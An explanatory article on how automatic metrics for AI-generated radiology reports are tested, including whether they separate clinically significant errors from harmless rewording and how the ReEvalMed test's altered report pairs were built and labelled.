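# Testing whether evaluation metrics separate clinically significant errors from harmless differences: discriminative and robustness scores

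## How medical report metrics work and how they have been checked

A radiology report describes what a scan or X-ray shows, and other doctors rely on it when they decide on treatment. Software can now draft these reports from the image alone. Developers grade the drafts with automatic metrics, which compare each draft with a correct report and return a score. A metric should penalize a draft that describes a 3-cm lung mass as 8 cm, because that error could change the patient's treatment, but not one that harmlessly writes "lesion" where the radiologist wrote "mass". *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of both examples, studied whether existing metrics can separate such cases.

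The correct report, usually written by a radiologist, is the reference report, and the draft compared with it is the candidate report. Candidates need grading because even the best models in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (2026) produced error-free reports for less than 45% of abnormal X-rays. Radiologists could grade candidates by hand, but not every time a developer tests a new version of a model on thousands of X-rays. Developers also use metrics to train models, and Li and colleagues warn that a metric that doesn't reflect what clinicians value may reward unsafe reports.

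### What the metrics compare

The oldest metrics count shared words. BLEU, developed for machine translation, calculates the share of runs of one or more consecutive words in the candidate that also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR matches single words, including some synonyms, and takes word order into account. None of the three gives extra weight to clinically important words. *RadSight* (2026), a study of models that interpret radiology images, avoids BLEU and ROUGE for reports because they don't account for how "no evidence of" reverses a diagnosis, and they penalize "heart enlargement" when the reference uses its synonym, "cardiomegaly".

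Counting shared words can score a dangerous error above a harmless rewording, as the opening example shows. One reference in the set that Li and colleagues built reads "Irregularly marginated 3-cm mass in the lingula" (the lingula is part of the left lung). That is seven words if "3-cm" counts as one. Changing the 3 to an 8 leaves six of the seven unchanged, for a score of 0.86. In the harmless pair, the reference is "A 3-cm mass" and the candidate is "A 3-cm lesion", so two of three words match and the score is 0.67. The gap is partly due to sentence length, since replacing "mass" with "lesion" in the longer sentence would also score 0.86. But rewording usually changes more than one word. "3-cm lesion with irregular margins in the lingula" shares only four of its eight words with the longer reference and scores 0.50, though it describes the same thing.

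*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact word matches with comparisons of contextual embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word from its surroundings. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, and the metric scores how close the candidate's words are to the reference's, so a paraphrase can score well. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", and adds that the score does not account for factual accuracy. BERTScore is likely to be weak at detecting size errors, because "3-cm" and "8-cm" appear in the same kinds of sentence.

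AlignScore is based on entailment, which means that one text supports another. For example, "the mass measures 3 cm" supports "there is a mass" but not "the mass measures 8 cm". In principle, checking entailment is a better way to evaluate a report than checking whether the words are similar. But judging entailment may require medical knowledge, and Li and colleagues attribute AlignScore's weaknesses to its lack of that knowledge.

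Most metrics built for radiology extract the medical content from both texts and compare only that. CheXbert-F1 uses a classifier that labels each report for 14 chest observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and measures agreement with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Some studies report only five of the 14, according to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*. Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024), in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, point out that such labels record whether a condition is present but not its location or severity. The labels also omit size, so CheXbert-F1 does not penalize the 8-cm mass.

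RadGraph-F1 keeps more of the detail by turning each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities, such as a body part or an observation, and whose edges are the relations between them. The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the score as the average of two F1 scores, one for nodes that match in text and type and one for edges that match in type and both end points. Because the text of a node has to match, writing "lesion" instead of "mass" means that neither the node nor any edge attached to it counts as a match.

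Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed *RaTEScore* to fix this problem with synonyms. The metric extracts entities of five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and the negated forms of the last two. It matches each candidate entity to the reference entity with the closest embedding, then applies a penalty factor to their similarity if the types differ, as they do between "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". Learned weights let a match between two abnormal findings count for more than a match between two normal ones. The metric repeats the calculation from reference to candidate, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two results. None of the five types is a measurement, so it is unclear how the score would reflect a wrong size.

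The newest family hands the comparison to a large language model. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a fairly small model on 100,000 report pairs that GPT-4 had annotated. The model lists the candidate's errors, sorts them into significant and insignificant, and counts the findings that match. The score is then

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors),

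or zero if nothing matches. Four matched findings and one significant error give 0.8. Insignificant errors do not enter the formula at all, so on paper a harmless rewording costs nothing. Everything depends on whether the model sorts the errors correctly.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) grades importance more finely. Its metric ignores normal findings and weights each abnormal one: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it needs no action, and 0 if it is benign or expected at the patient's age. A finding that appears in both reports receives a credit of w × w/(w + e), where w is its weight and e is 0.5 times the number of significant mistakes in its details. The metric subtracts the weights of any false findings from the total credit, then divides the result by the total weight of the findings in the reference report. Suppose the 3-cm mass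 has a weight of 0.5, the rubric's weight for nodules. The rubric allows a size error of 4 mm in larger nodules, so an error of 5 cm counts as significant and reduces the credit from 0.5 to 0.25. A report with no other abnormal finding then scores 0.5. If the only change is "lesion" in place of "mass", the report scores 1.

### The usual check: correlation with radiologists

A metric that handles one example well may still fail in practice, so metrics need testing. This testing is called meta-evaluation, and for chest X-ray reports it has mostly relied on one dataset.

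Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, drew 50 studies at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with their reports. They matched each of the 50 reference reports with four candidates. No report-writing model produced these. The team searched the reports in the training portion of MIMIC-CXR and took the one that scored highest against the reference on each of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, a CheXbert similarity and RadGraph-F1. Six board-certified radiologists, who did not know where the candidates came from, went through the resulting 200 report pairs and counted errors in six categories:

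- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
- an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

In every category they counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately.

To check a metric, a researcher scores the same 200 pairs with it and asks whether higher scores go with fewer errors. The common measure is Kendall's tau. It takes the report pairs two at a time and looks at whether the metric and the radiologists rank them the same way round. Leaving ties aside,

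tau = (agreements − disagreements) / (all comparisons),

so identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Pearson's r, the other usual choice, measures how closely the scores and the error counts follow a straight line. Against the total number of errors, Ostmeier and colleagues found a tau of 0.32 for AlignScore, 0.35 for BLEU, 0.49 for BERTScore, 0.56 for ROUGE-L, 0.57 for RadGraph-F1 and 0.63 for GREEN. Baharoon and colleagues counted significant errors only and report between 0.61 and 0.71 for CRIMSON, depending on which of the four groups of candidates they used.

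A metric with a tau near zero is of little use for ranking reports. But tau depends heavily on which reports are scored. In the same analysis, BLEU's tau is 0.52 on the candidates selected using BLEU and 0.13 on those selected using RadGraph-F1. Yu and colleagues note that their selection method favours fairly good candidates, so the results may not apply to drafts that differ greatly from the reference.

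### Why one correlation hides the kind of failure

A metric can miss serious errors or lower the score for harmless rewording, and the two faults can produce the same correlation. For example, two invented metrics, P and Q, might each score four candidate reports.

| Candidate | Significant errors | Metric P | Metric Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded throughout, content correct | 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
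| Copied word for word, except for one wrong size | 1 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Two serious errors | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three serious errors | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

P does not detect the wrong size. Q does, but it takes almost half the marks off a correct report for its wording. Both wrongly rank the second candidate above the first and get the other five comparisons right, so both have a tau of 4/6, or 0.67. Pearson's r, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, is 0.94 for P and 0.83 for Q, so P scores higher even though it misses the wrong size.

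Ostmeier and colleagues use ReXVal's total error count so that their results are comparable with earlier ones, but they concede that it does not distinguish significant errors from insignificant ones. Li and colleagues object that none of the six categories properly covers size, so the 8-cm mass would have to go under another one, and that the radiologists, who often disagreed in their counts, gave no reasons for calling an error significant. The candidates are also real reports on other patients and tend to differ from the reference in several ways at once, so when a score drops, nobody can tell which difference caused it.

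Real metrics also show this gap. Zhao and colleagues had radiologists grade full-length reports from 0 to 5 and correlated the grades with the scores from several metrics. They also had a language model rewrite 847 reports in two ways, once using synonyms that kept the meaning and once reversing the meaning. Any usable metric should score the synonym version higher.

| Metric | Pearson correlation with radiologists' grades | Synonym version scored above opposite version |
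|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.653 | 67.0% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.624 | 46.3% |
| BERTScore | 0.599 | 14.0% |
| METEOR | 0.599 | 16.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.572 | 11.7% |
| CheXbert | 0.496 | 66.6% |
| BLEU | 0.409 | 11.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%. BERTScore has a respectable correlation, but in about six cases out of seven it scored the reversed report at least as high as the faithful one. CheXbert has a clearly lower correlation but did almost as well as the best metric. The word count above probably explains this, since reversing a finding can take a single "no", whereas a synonym rewrite changes words throughout the text.

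Baharoon and colleagues found something similar with 30 pass-or-fail cases on which three chest radiologists had agreed. ROUGE-L passed two of the 30 and none of the three that tested paraphrase, although its tau on ReXVal ranged from 0.54 to 0.67 in their own analysis. CRIMSON passed all 30, but the same team created both the metric and the cases.

A pass rate does not show why a metric fails. When BERTScore ranks a reversed report above a faithful one, it may have scored the reversed report too high or the faithful one, reworded with synonyms, too low. Telling which requires separate scores for each kind of change. Dawidowicz and colleagues compared such scores on 979 reports that they had altered by hand with changes of known importance. They deleted a sentence that named a disease from some reports and a sentence of no diagnostic interest from others. BLEU (in its four-word version) averaged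 0.74 in both cases, and ROUGE-L averaged 0.85. BERTScore barely penalized misplaced findings. It averaged 0.99 when they replaced the word for a finding's location with a wrong one, slightly more than the 0.97 it averaged when they blanked out a word like "the".

Li and colleagues turned the idea into a general test with 400 report pairs, each a reference report and an altered version of it. The alteration is a significant error in 200 pairs and an insignificant variation in the other 200. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which later reused these pairs, explains that the two sets are kept apart because a single score can fall by the same amount for a dangerous error as for a harmless difference. The test therefore gives each metric two scores. The Discriminative Score is the metric's average on the significant errors and should be low, while the Robustness Score is its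 average on the insignificant variations and should be high. In the invented example, metric P would fail on the first score and metric Q on the second.

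## Deciding which errors are clinically significant

Someone has to sort the report pairs into the two sets before averaging a metric's scores on each. Li and colleagues count a difference between two reports as a significant error if it could change the patient's diagnosis, treatment or follow-up, and as an insignificant variation if a doctor would do the same thing after reading either report. They developed this criterion by consulting clinicians and published guidelines, such as the Fleischner Society's on lung nodules found by chance.

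Under this criterion, a false statement can be harmless. One reference report places the tip of a breathing tube within 1 cm of the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, and the altered version places it within 0.9 cm. Either position requires pulling the tube back, so the difference counts as clinically insignificant.

### Error aspects and error types

Li and colleagues sort the differences by what they concern (the error aspect) and by how the content changes (the error type). The twelve aspects are location, severity, description (the shape and margins of a finding), negation, size or distance, comparison with earlier scans, the type of scan, internal contradiction, uncertainty, terminology, noise (typing and grammar mistakes) and stylistic variation. The error types are omission, inaccuracy and fabrication. If the reference reads "pleural effusion on the left" (fluid around the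 left lung), dropping "on the left" is an omission and writing "on the right" is an inaccuracy. Adding "on the left" when the reference includes no side is a fabrication.

They judge that location, severity, description and comparison have the most clinical impact. For each of these four aspects, the test set has ten significant and ten insignificant pairs of every error type, or 120 pairs with each label. Each of the other eight aspects has ten pairs with each label, of mixed error types, which brings the total to 200 pairs with each label.

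The aspect alone therefore never determines whether a change is labelled significant. Even noise can be harmless, as when "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed area of lung) is misspelled "atelectasi", or significant, as when a slip turns "most likely due to low lung volumes" into "unlikely the cause". The aspects also overlap. In the example of a significant stylistic variation, the reference describes more fluid around the left lung, while the altered version, in lay wording, describes more around the right. Most doctors would call that a location error, so a metric's score on a single aspect is only a rough guide to the kinds of error it misses.

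### The clinical reasons for the labels

Each pair comes with a written reason for its label, and for significant errors the reason is usually that the error could affect a treatment decision. In a lung cancer case, the altered report changes "medial right apex" to "medial left and right apex", so disease at the top of one lung becomes disease in both. Doctors stage lung cancer with the TNM system, which grades the primary tumor (T), the lymph nodes (N) and spread to other sites (M). The extra "left" could move the patient from M0, no spread, to M1a, spread within the chest. Doctors might then replace surgery or precisely aimed radiotherapy, either of which could cure the patient, with drugs that treat the whole body. Changing "left retrocardiac opacity" to "opacity behind the heart on the left side" wouldn't affect treatment, because both phrases describe the same location.

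Tumor size affects the T-stage in the same system. A report that calls a 3-cm mass "very large" contains no wrong number, but Li and colleagues label the error significant because a reader might take the tumor to be 5 cm or more, assign a higher T-stage and rule out surgery. The 8-cm error from the opening example is worse because, on size alone, it would move the tumor from T1 to T4. The example of an insignificant difference for this aspect adds a normal measurement of the heart's width to a report about broken ribs.

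If a report falsely says "right pneumothorax" instead of "no pneumothoraces", a doctor would think that air had leaked into the space around the lung. A patient with heart failure would then probably get an unnecessary emergency chest tube, and treatment of the heart would be delayed. Leaving out a remark about food in the esophagus is also classed as a negation error, but it rarely affects care.

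Rewording a hedged statement is clinically significant if it removes the doubt. If "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia" becomes "represents atelectasis", a doctor may withhold antibiotics from a patient with pneumonia. Changing "may be" to "appears to be" keeps the doubt, and Li and colleagues expect the next steps to stay the same. They also consider it harmless to replace "endotracheal tube" with a lay term such as "breathing tube", but not to replace "pleural effusion" with "pleural empyema", because an empyema is infected fluid that needs urgent drainage.

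### Borderline labels

Some labels are harder to defend. One pair labeled insignificant changes "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present". An infiltrate is a hazy area that often means infection. Both versions express uncertainty, but "likely" expresses much more confidence than "possible". If a patient has a fever and a cough, a doctor might wait for another X-ray after reading the first version but prescribe antibiotics after reading the second. The label is right only if the new wording would not change that decision.

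Another pair omits "on the right" from "blunting of the costophrenic angle on the right", a sign that often means a little fluid where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Li and colleagues consider this tolerable because clinicians can find the side by looking at the images. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any omission, even leaving out a whole finding, since the image shows that too. It also assumes that the report's reader can see the image.

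Lu and colleagues had a language model study the same 400 pairs and describe typical patterns for each label, and some of these patterns are stricter. Under them, shortening "left upper lobe nodule" to "pulmonary nodule" counts as significant, and so does shortening "fracture of L3 vertebral body" to "lumbar fracture", although an image of the spine would show which vertebra had broken. The best defense of the lenient label is probably that the finding matters less for the patient's care. A nodule may be cancer and may need a biopsy, whereas slight blunting often needs no action.

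Follow-up is the most loosely defined part of the criterion. Lu and colleagues made further pairs of their own and asked a clinician to check some of them. In two pairs, the reference described a normal chest X-ray, while the altered version described an image too poor to interpret and advised repeating it. Both pairs were labelled "significant". The clinician disagreed because the only consequence was a repeat image. But a repeat image is follow-up, so the original label fits the criterion as worded. The clinician seems to have applied a higher threshold, closer to serious harm. Li and colleagues used a lower threshold, since they included unnecessary imaging in their written reasons for calling an error significant.

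### When the patient changes the label

The right label can also depend on the patient. CRIMSON, a metric built by Baharoon and colleagues, takes account of the patient's age and the indication (the reason for the scan) when they are available. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is normal in a 75-year-old, so leaving it out of the report is harmless. In a 25-year-old it is unusual enough that a doctor may need to act, and the same omission can count as a missed finding with a weight of 0.5.

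The indication could reverse several of the labels above. A dropped "right" matters more if the doctor ordered the X-ray to plan how to drain fluid from that side. Another pair labeled insignificant changes "No pleural effusion is seen" to "There is no definite pleural effusion", which is a weaker answer if the scan was meant to rule out an effusion.

The 400 pairs cannot reflect such differences because they contain report text without the patient's age or other demographic details. Each label therefore has to describe the usual consequences. Three of the 30 pass-or-fail cases that Baharoon and colleagues wrote test sensitivity to context, and none of the eight metrics other than CRIMSON passed any of them. This is unsurprising because the other metrics compare the two texts without accounting for the patient.

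### How far radiologists agree

Radiologists can be expected to disagree often when so much is left to their judgment. Li and colleagues measured how closely the six radiologists who counted errors for ReXVal agreed. For each error category in each of the four groups of 50 candidates, they calculated the Pearson correlation between every two radiologists' counts and averaged the results. Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest of the four groups' averages.

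| Error category | Correlation, significant errors | Correlation, insignificant errors |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Omitted finding | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.31 |
| Comparison not in the reference | 0.12 to 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Omitted comparison | 0.12 to 0.41 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

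The radiologists agreed more on significant errors than on insignificant ones in 22 of the 24 combinations of category and group. But none of the correlations is high, and Li and colleagues conclude that the radiologists had no consensus on how many errors there were or which were clinically significant.

That conclusion may be too strong, because splitting the counts so finely lowers the correlations by itself. If most reports contain no error of a given category and significance, each correlation depends on a handful of reports. Suppose that two radiologists each record one such error in 2 of 50 reports and none in the other 48. The Pearson correlation is then

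r = (both × neither − only first × only second) / (2 × 48),

where "both" is the number of reports in which both radiologists record an error, and so on. If they pick different reports, r = (0 × 46 − 2 × 2)/96 = −0.04, even though they agree that 46 of the 50 reports have no such error. If they have one report in common, r = (1 × 47 − 1 × 1)/96 = 0.48. A single report makes the difference between no correlation and one of the best in the table. The slightly negative values for insignificant comparisons are what one would expect if the radiologists marked a few reports each and rarely the same ones.

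Counts this low do occur. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* describes a study in which radiologists found an average of 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI-written report. At that rate, 50 reports would contain two or three errors in each of six categories if the errors were spread evenly. ReXVal's candidate reports probably contain more errors, although Yu and colleagues chose fairly good ones.

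The correlations also reflect several kinds of disagreement. If two radiologists notice the same error but disagree on whether it matters, one counts it as significant and the other as insignificant, which tends to lower both correlations. Correlations also tend to fall when one radiologist classifies a misplaced finding as a location error and the other counts it as a false finding and an omission. The table therefore cannot show how often radiologists would disagree about significance alone.

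Hospitals have a similar problem when radiologists review each other's work. Many use Radpeer, a scoring system in which 1 means that the reviewer agrees with the original reading and 2 to 4 mark increasingly serious discrepancies. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 radiologists scored 25 cases that a quality assurance database had recorded as discrepancies. The study measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale and only 0.20 when the researchers merged the scores into two groups, 1 or 2 against 3 or 4 (the scores that lead to further review). In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists did not agree that there was a discrepancy.

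Radpeer mainly grades how avoidable a mistake was, so this tests clinical significance only indirectly. The set also contains only discrepancies, which leaves out the easy cases on which reviewers would agree. But personal habit does seem to affect the scores. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites earlier data from a single institution, where some radiologists never gave a score of 2 and others gave it in up to 7.3% of their reviews.

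Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists scored the discrepancies between original CT reports and specialists' second readings in 70 cases of one bone marrow cancer, with a kappa of 0.67. The clinicians who checked the 400 pairs also had a fairly narrow task, because each pair contained one deliberate change and they did not have to search for errors. They may have agreed more often than the radiologists in ReXVal, but Li and colleagues do not report how often they agreed.

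### A yes/no label or a scale

A yes/no label doesn't distinguish errors by severity. A missed small nodule and a missed tension pneumothorax, which can kill within minutes, both count as significant. Several researchers have tried to grade severity instead.

Lu and colleagues ask language models to label errors as critical, significant or insignificant. An error is significant if it would meaningfully alter or mislead a clinical decision. They reserve "critical" for contradictions within a report, such as describing a catheter as badly placed after reporting its removal, rather than for errors that would do more harm. A contradiction about a catheter could therefore rank above reporting a 3-cm mass as 8 cm. Li and colleagues use a similar order in their own five-step scale, ranking a contradiction above several significant errors together because it destroys the doctor's trust in the report.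 The opposite order seems at least as reasonable, since a doctor who notices a contradiction will check the image, while a plausible wrong size gives no reason to check. Lu and colleagues accept that the line between critical and significant is subjective, and they merge the two levels when they score the models.

Fixed rules can make these decisions less subjective. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted errors into the work of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated health-record system. Preset rules determined each error's harm tier. The tiers condense the nine categories of the medication error index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP).

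| Tier | Potential harm | NCC MERP categories |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No plausible effect on the patient | A–B |
| S1 | Reaches the patient, but causes no harm or only requires monitoring | C–D |
| S2 | Temporary harm that requires treatment | E–F |
| S3 | Permanent harm, life-sustaining treatment or death | G–I |

The rules assign each error a tier based on the type of error, the task and the patient's laboratory results. For example, failing to order a magnesium replacement is S3 if the patient's level is below 1.0 mg/dL. A tenfold overdose is also S3, while a dose ten times too low is S2. Everyone who applies the rules will reach the same tier, but it may still be wrong, and no clinician reviewed the assignments. The sharp cutoff also separates patients at 0.99 and 1.01 mg/dL, whose risk is nearly identical. Chest X-ray reports contain few numbers on which to base such rules.

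CRIMSON combines rules with a language model's judgment. Baharoon and colleagues adapted its four levels from *ReFiSco*, a dataset of radiologists' evaluations of reports, with advice from chest radiologists. If the reference contains only a tension pneumothorax (weight 1) and a nodule (weight 0.5), a report that misses the nodule scores 1/1.5, or 0.67, and one that misses the pneumothorax scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. With a yes/no label, each report would have one significant error.

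For mistakes in the details of a finding, CRIMSON returns to a binary label of significant or not significant. Significant errors include naming the wrong lung and changing "small" to "large", but not writing "apical" for "lateral" within the same lobe or changing "small" to "tiny". A size error is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules under 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger nodules.

Baharoon and colleagues compared the levels that the language model assigned with those that three radiologists assigned. The model chose the same level as the radiologists in 81.6%, 80.5% and 75.4% of cases, respectively, and most disagreements were between neighboring levels. The comparison covers only errors that both the model and the radiologist found, so it comes closer to isolating the judgment of severity than the ReXVal correlations do. The percentages include agreement by chance, which kappa would have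 corrected for.

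## Making the altered reports

Radiologists would struggle to say whether a flawed report deserves a score of 0.6 or 0.7. Altering a correct report on purpose avoids that question, because the score should fall if the change could affect the patient's care and stay close to what an exact copy of the reference would get if the change is harmless.

### Where the two expectations come from

Both expectations come from software testing. Programmers who don't know a program's correct output can still change the input in a known way and check that the output responds as it should. This is called metamorphic testing, and Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it to language models in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the output. In their directional tests, the change should move the output in a particular direction, if at all. They ran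 both kinds of test on commercial software that rates how positive a text is. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the rating, but Google's software failed 20.8% of these tests. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but the same software rated the tweet clearly more positive in 34.6% of tests.

In the same year, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed testing models on groups of nearly identical examples with different correct answers, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A model that relies on superficial cues will tend to give such examples the same answer. For this reason, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) apply the idea to medical notes in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*.

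A metric also takes in text and returns an output, so the same tests work on metrics. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, wrote 34 templates for altering texts in six tasks, including translation and summarization. Most templates damage the text in one respect. Others are harmless, such as writing "two hours" for "2 hours", and should not lower the score. Fifteen annotators judged how much each kind of change damages a text, and the team compared their judgments with each metric:

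deviation = (change in human score) − (change in metric's score)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. If people take off 0.8 for a wrong number and the metric takes off 0.1, the deviation is −0.8 − (−0.1) = −0.7. If people take off nothing for a synonym and the metric takes off 0.3, the deviation is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. The metric is too lenient when the deviation is negative and too strict when it is positive. Li and colleagues look for the same two faults, but use a yes/no label instead of the human penalty.

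Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, took more care to change one thing at a time. They made 35 kinds of change to machine translations, about 1,000 examples of most kinds, and checked whether each metric scored the original translation above the altered one. BERTScore did so 98% of the time and BLEU 79%. But every alteration made the translation worse, so a metric could pass by penalizing any change at all. To see whether the metrics penalized serious errors more, the team calculated

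sensitivity = (drop in score after the change) / (drop in score for an empty text).

BERTScore's sensitivity was 0.044 for a wrong number, classed as a critical error, and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case, classed as a minor one. It was therefore more than seven times as sensitive to the minor error.

The closest forerunner of the test for medical reports puts a harmless change and a harmful one in direct competition. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, started from a reference such as "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year". They made a paraphrase, which gives the amount in words, and a near copy with the amount changed to $814 billion. The metric passes if

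score(reference, paraphrase) > score(reference, near copy with an error).

The comparison is hardest when the paraphrase looks as different as possible from the reference and the faulty text as similar as possible. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore did no better than chance. BERTScore's results differ so much between the two studies because the altered translations in *DEMETR* are usually further from the reference in wording as well as in meaning. A metric that only measures similarity will therefore rank most of them correctly.

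### How Li and colleagues made the 400 pairs

Li and colleagues started with 70 reference reports. They drew 50 at random from MIMIC-CXR, and experienced radiologists picked the other 20 from ReXVal for being rich in information. ReXVal also draws on MIMIC-CXR, so the whole test reflects the reporting habits of one US medical center. The 400 pairs use only these 70 references, so each reference appears in almost six pairs on average.

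The team then prompted a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to rewrite each reference by changing a single error aspect, so that any drop in the score would have a clear cause. The version they used has 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the full model. They kept most of the surrounding text for significant errors but often cut it for insignificant variations, which makes the two sets harder to compare.

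Experienced clinicians reviewed every pair, which is very important because such a small model did the rewriting. Li and colleagues say the clinicians generally found the rewrites acceptable, but don't report how many needed correcting or replacing. They say this manual review is the main obstacle to building a larger set.

In each set of 200 pairs, 120 cover the four aspects with the most clinical impact and 80 cover the other eight. Li and colleagues say that the 80 pairs mix all three error types, but Lu and colleagues, who use the same pairs, list them as inaccuracies only.

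This split also determines how much each aspect counts toward the average. Location supplies 30 of the 200 pairs in each set, and size or distance only 10. If a metric gave a full score to every report with a wrong size or distance and zero to every report with another significant error, its Discriminative Score would be 10/200 = 0.05. That looks almost perfect, even though the metric would give a full score to a report that described a 3-cm mass as 8 cm. Readers therefore need the scores for each aspect as well as the average.

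In some examples that Li and colleagues discuss, the model changed more than the intended aspect. In a pair meant to test the description of a mass, the altered report changes "irregularly marginated" to "smoothly marginated", but also changes "has grown" to "no change", which is a comparison error. In a pair meant to test severity, the altered report adds "diffuse severe opacities bilaterally" to a report of a single patch of consolidation. This makes the disease sound worse, but also introduces findings in places where the reference had none. A metric could penalize either report without being sensitive to the aspect being tested. The labels are still right, so these extra changes affect the scores for single aspects more than the overall averages.

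### Two meanings of "paired"

Each of the 400 pairs consists of a reference and one altered version. "Paired" can also mean that the same reference has both a significant and an insignificant alteration, but "matched" is a clearer term for that. For example, matched alterations of a report describing a 3-cm mass would be one version with the wrong size and another that only rewords the report.

Matched alterations use the same references in both sets, so differences between reports don't skew the comparison. For example, if a metric counts shared words, changing one word lowers a 10-word report's score by a tenth and a 50-word report's by a fiftieth. If the significant errors happened to be in longer reports, the metric would seem to penalize them too little, even if it treated every changed word alike.

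Li and colleagues do not state that their 400 pairs are matched. Each reference appears so often that many probably supply pairs to both sets, but the averages do not use that link. Li and colleagues' separate test of increasing severity is matched, with four reports from ReXVal, each in five versions that range from a change of style to a contradiction. *RadSEM* (2026) does the same on a much larger scale, with 2,448 groups of reports at five quality levels. A metric has to score each level above the next lower one, and a tie counts as a failure.

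Some medical test sets pair a faulty text with a correct one but include no harmlessly altered version. The four sets that Zhang and Beheshti use contain pairs of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair differ by one sentence, which contains an error in one note and is correct in the other. Ghafouri similarly compares faulty and correct work by AI agents on 162 tasks. Such sets show whether an evaluator can accept a correct text, but not whether it would still accept it after a harmless rewording.

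| Test set | Contents | Significant and insignificant alterations matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, main set | 400 pairs from 70 references | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues, severity test | 4 references, five versions each | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 847 reports, each with a synonym version and an opposite version | Yes |
| *RadSEM* | 2,448 groups, five quality levels each | Graded by quality instead |
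| Lu and colleagues, synthetic set | 2,000 references, two versions each | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, Open-i set | 50 references, one version each | No |
| Zhang and Beheshti | 680 pairs of a faulty and a correct note | No harmless alteration |
| Ghafouri | Faulty and correct agent work on 162 tasks | No harmless alteration |

Even with matched references, the amount of change can differ between altered reports and affect the comparison. Zhao and colleagues asked for the opposite of the whole report, which may reverse several findings at once, and their synonym versions may change many words or few.

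### A larger set of 4,000 pairs

Lu and colleagues built a much larger matched set, mainly to train their own evaluators. They sampled 2,000 references from the roughly 227,000 reports in MIMIC-CXR, across four length bands to include both short and long reports. They used keyword filters to pick reports that suited each kind of error, since a model cannot omit a location from a report that gives none.

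Lu and colleagues guided the alterations with a definition of each kind of error and with patterns that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had drawn from the original 400 pairs. They did not allow the model to reuse or paraphrase those pairs when it generated new ones. That should prevent copying, but the new pairs still depend on the original judgments about which errors matter. If the original labels understate the importance of a missing "left" or "right", for example, the patterns may do the same. The larger set is therefore not an independent check on the smaller one.

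For every reference, the same model wrote one version with a significant error and one with a harmless variation. It was instructed to leave the rest of the report unchanged and keep the length within 20% of the original. The four main aspects have three error types each, which together with eight other categories makes 4 × 3 + 8 = 20 categories. Each category has 100 pairs with a significant error and 100 with a harmless variation, for a total of 20 × 200 = 4,000 pairs.

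Automatic checks rejected empty outputs and reports of unreasonable length. A clinician then reviewed a random sample of 400 pairs, half with each label, and flagged 28, or 7% (an appendix gives the sample as 100 pairs). At that rate, about 280 of the 4,000 pairs in the full set would be faulty. Most of the 4,000 have had no human check, unlike the 400 pairs of the original test.

Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) report a similar error rate in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*. They had GPT-4.1 add one to three significant errors to a report and then check in a separate step whether the result was medically plausible. If it was not, the model tried again, up to five times. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports still found six implausible. The two error rates do not measure quite the same thing, because a plausible report can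 also have the wrong label.

### How faulty pairs would distort the scores

The 28 flagged pairs had three main kinds of fault: the wrong severity label, a failed injection, or a change that did not fit the intended aspect. Lu and colleagues describe seven cases but do not say how many pairs had each fault. Each fault would distort the scores differently if such pairs were used to test a metric.

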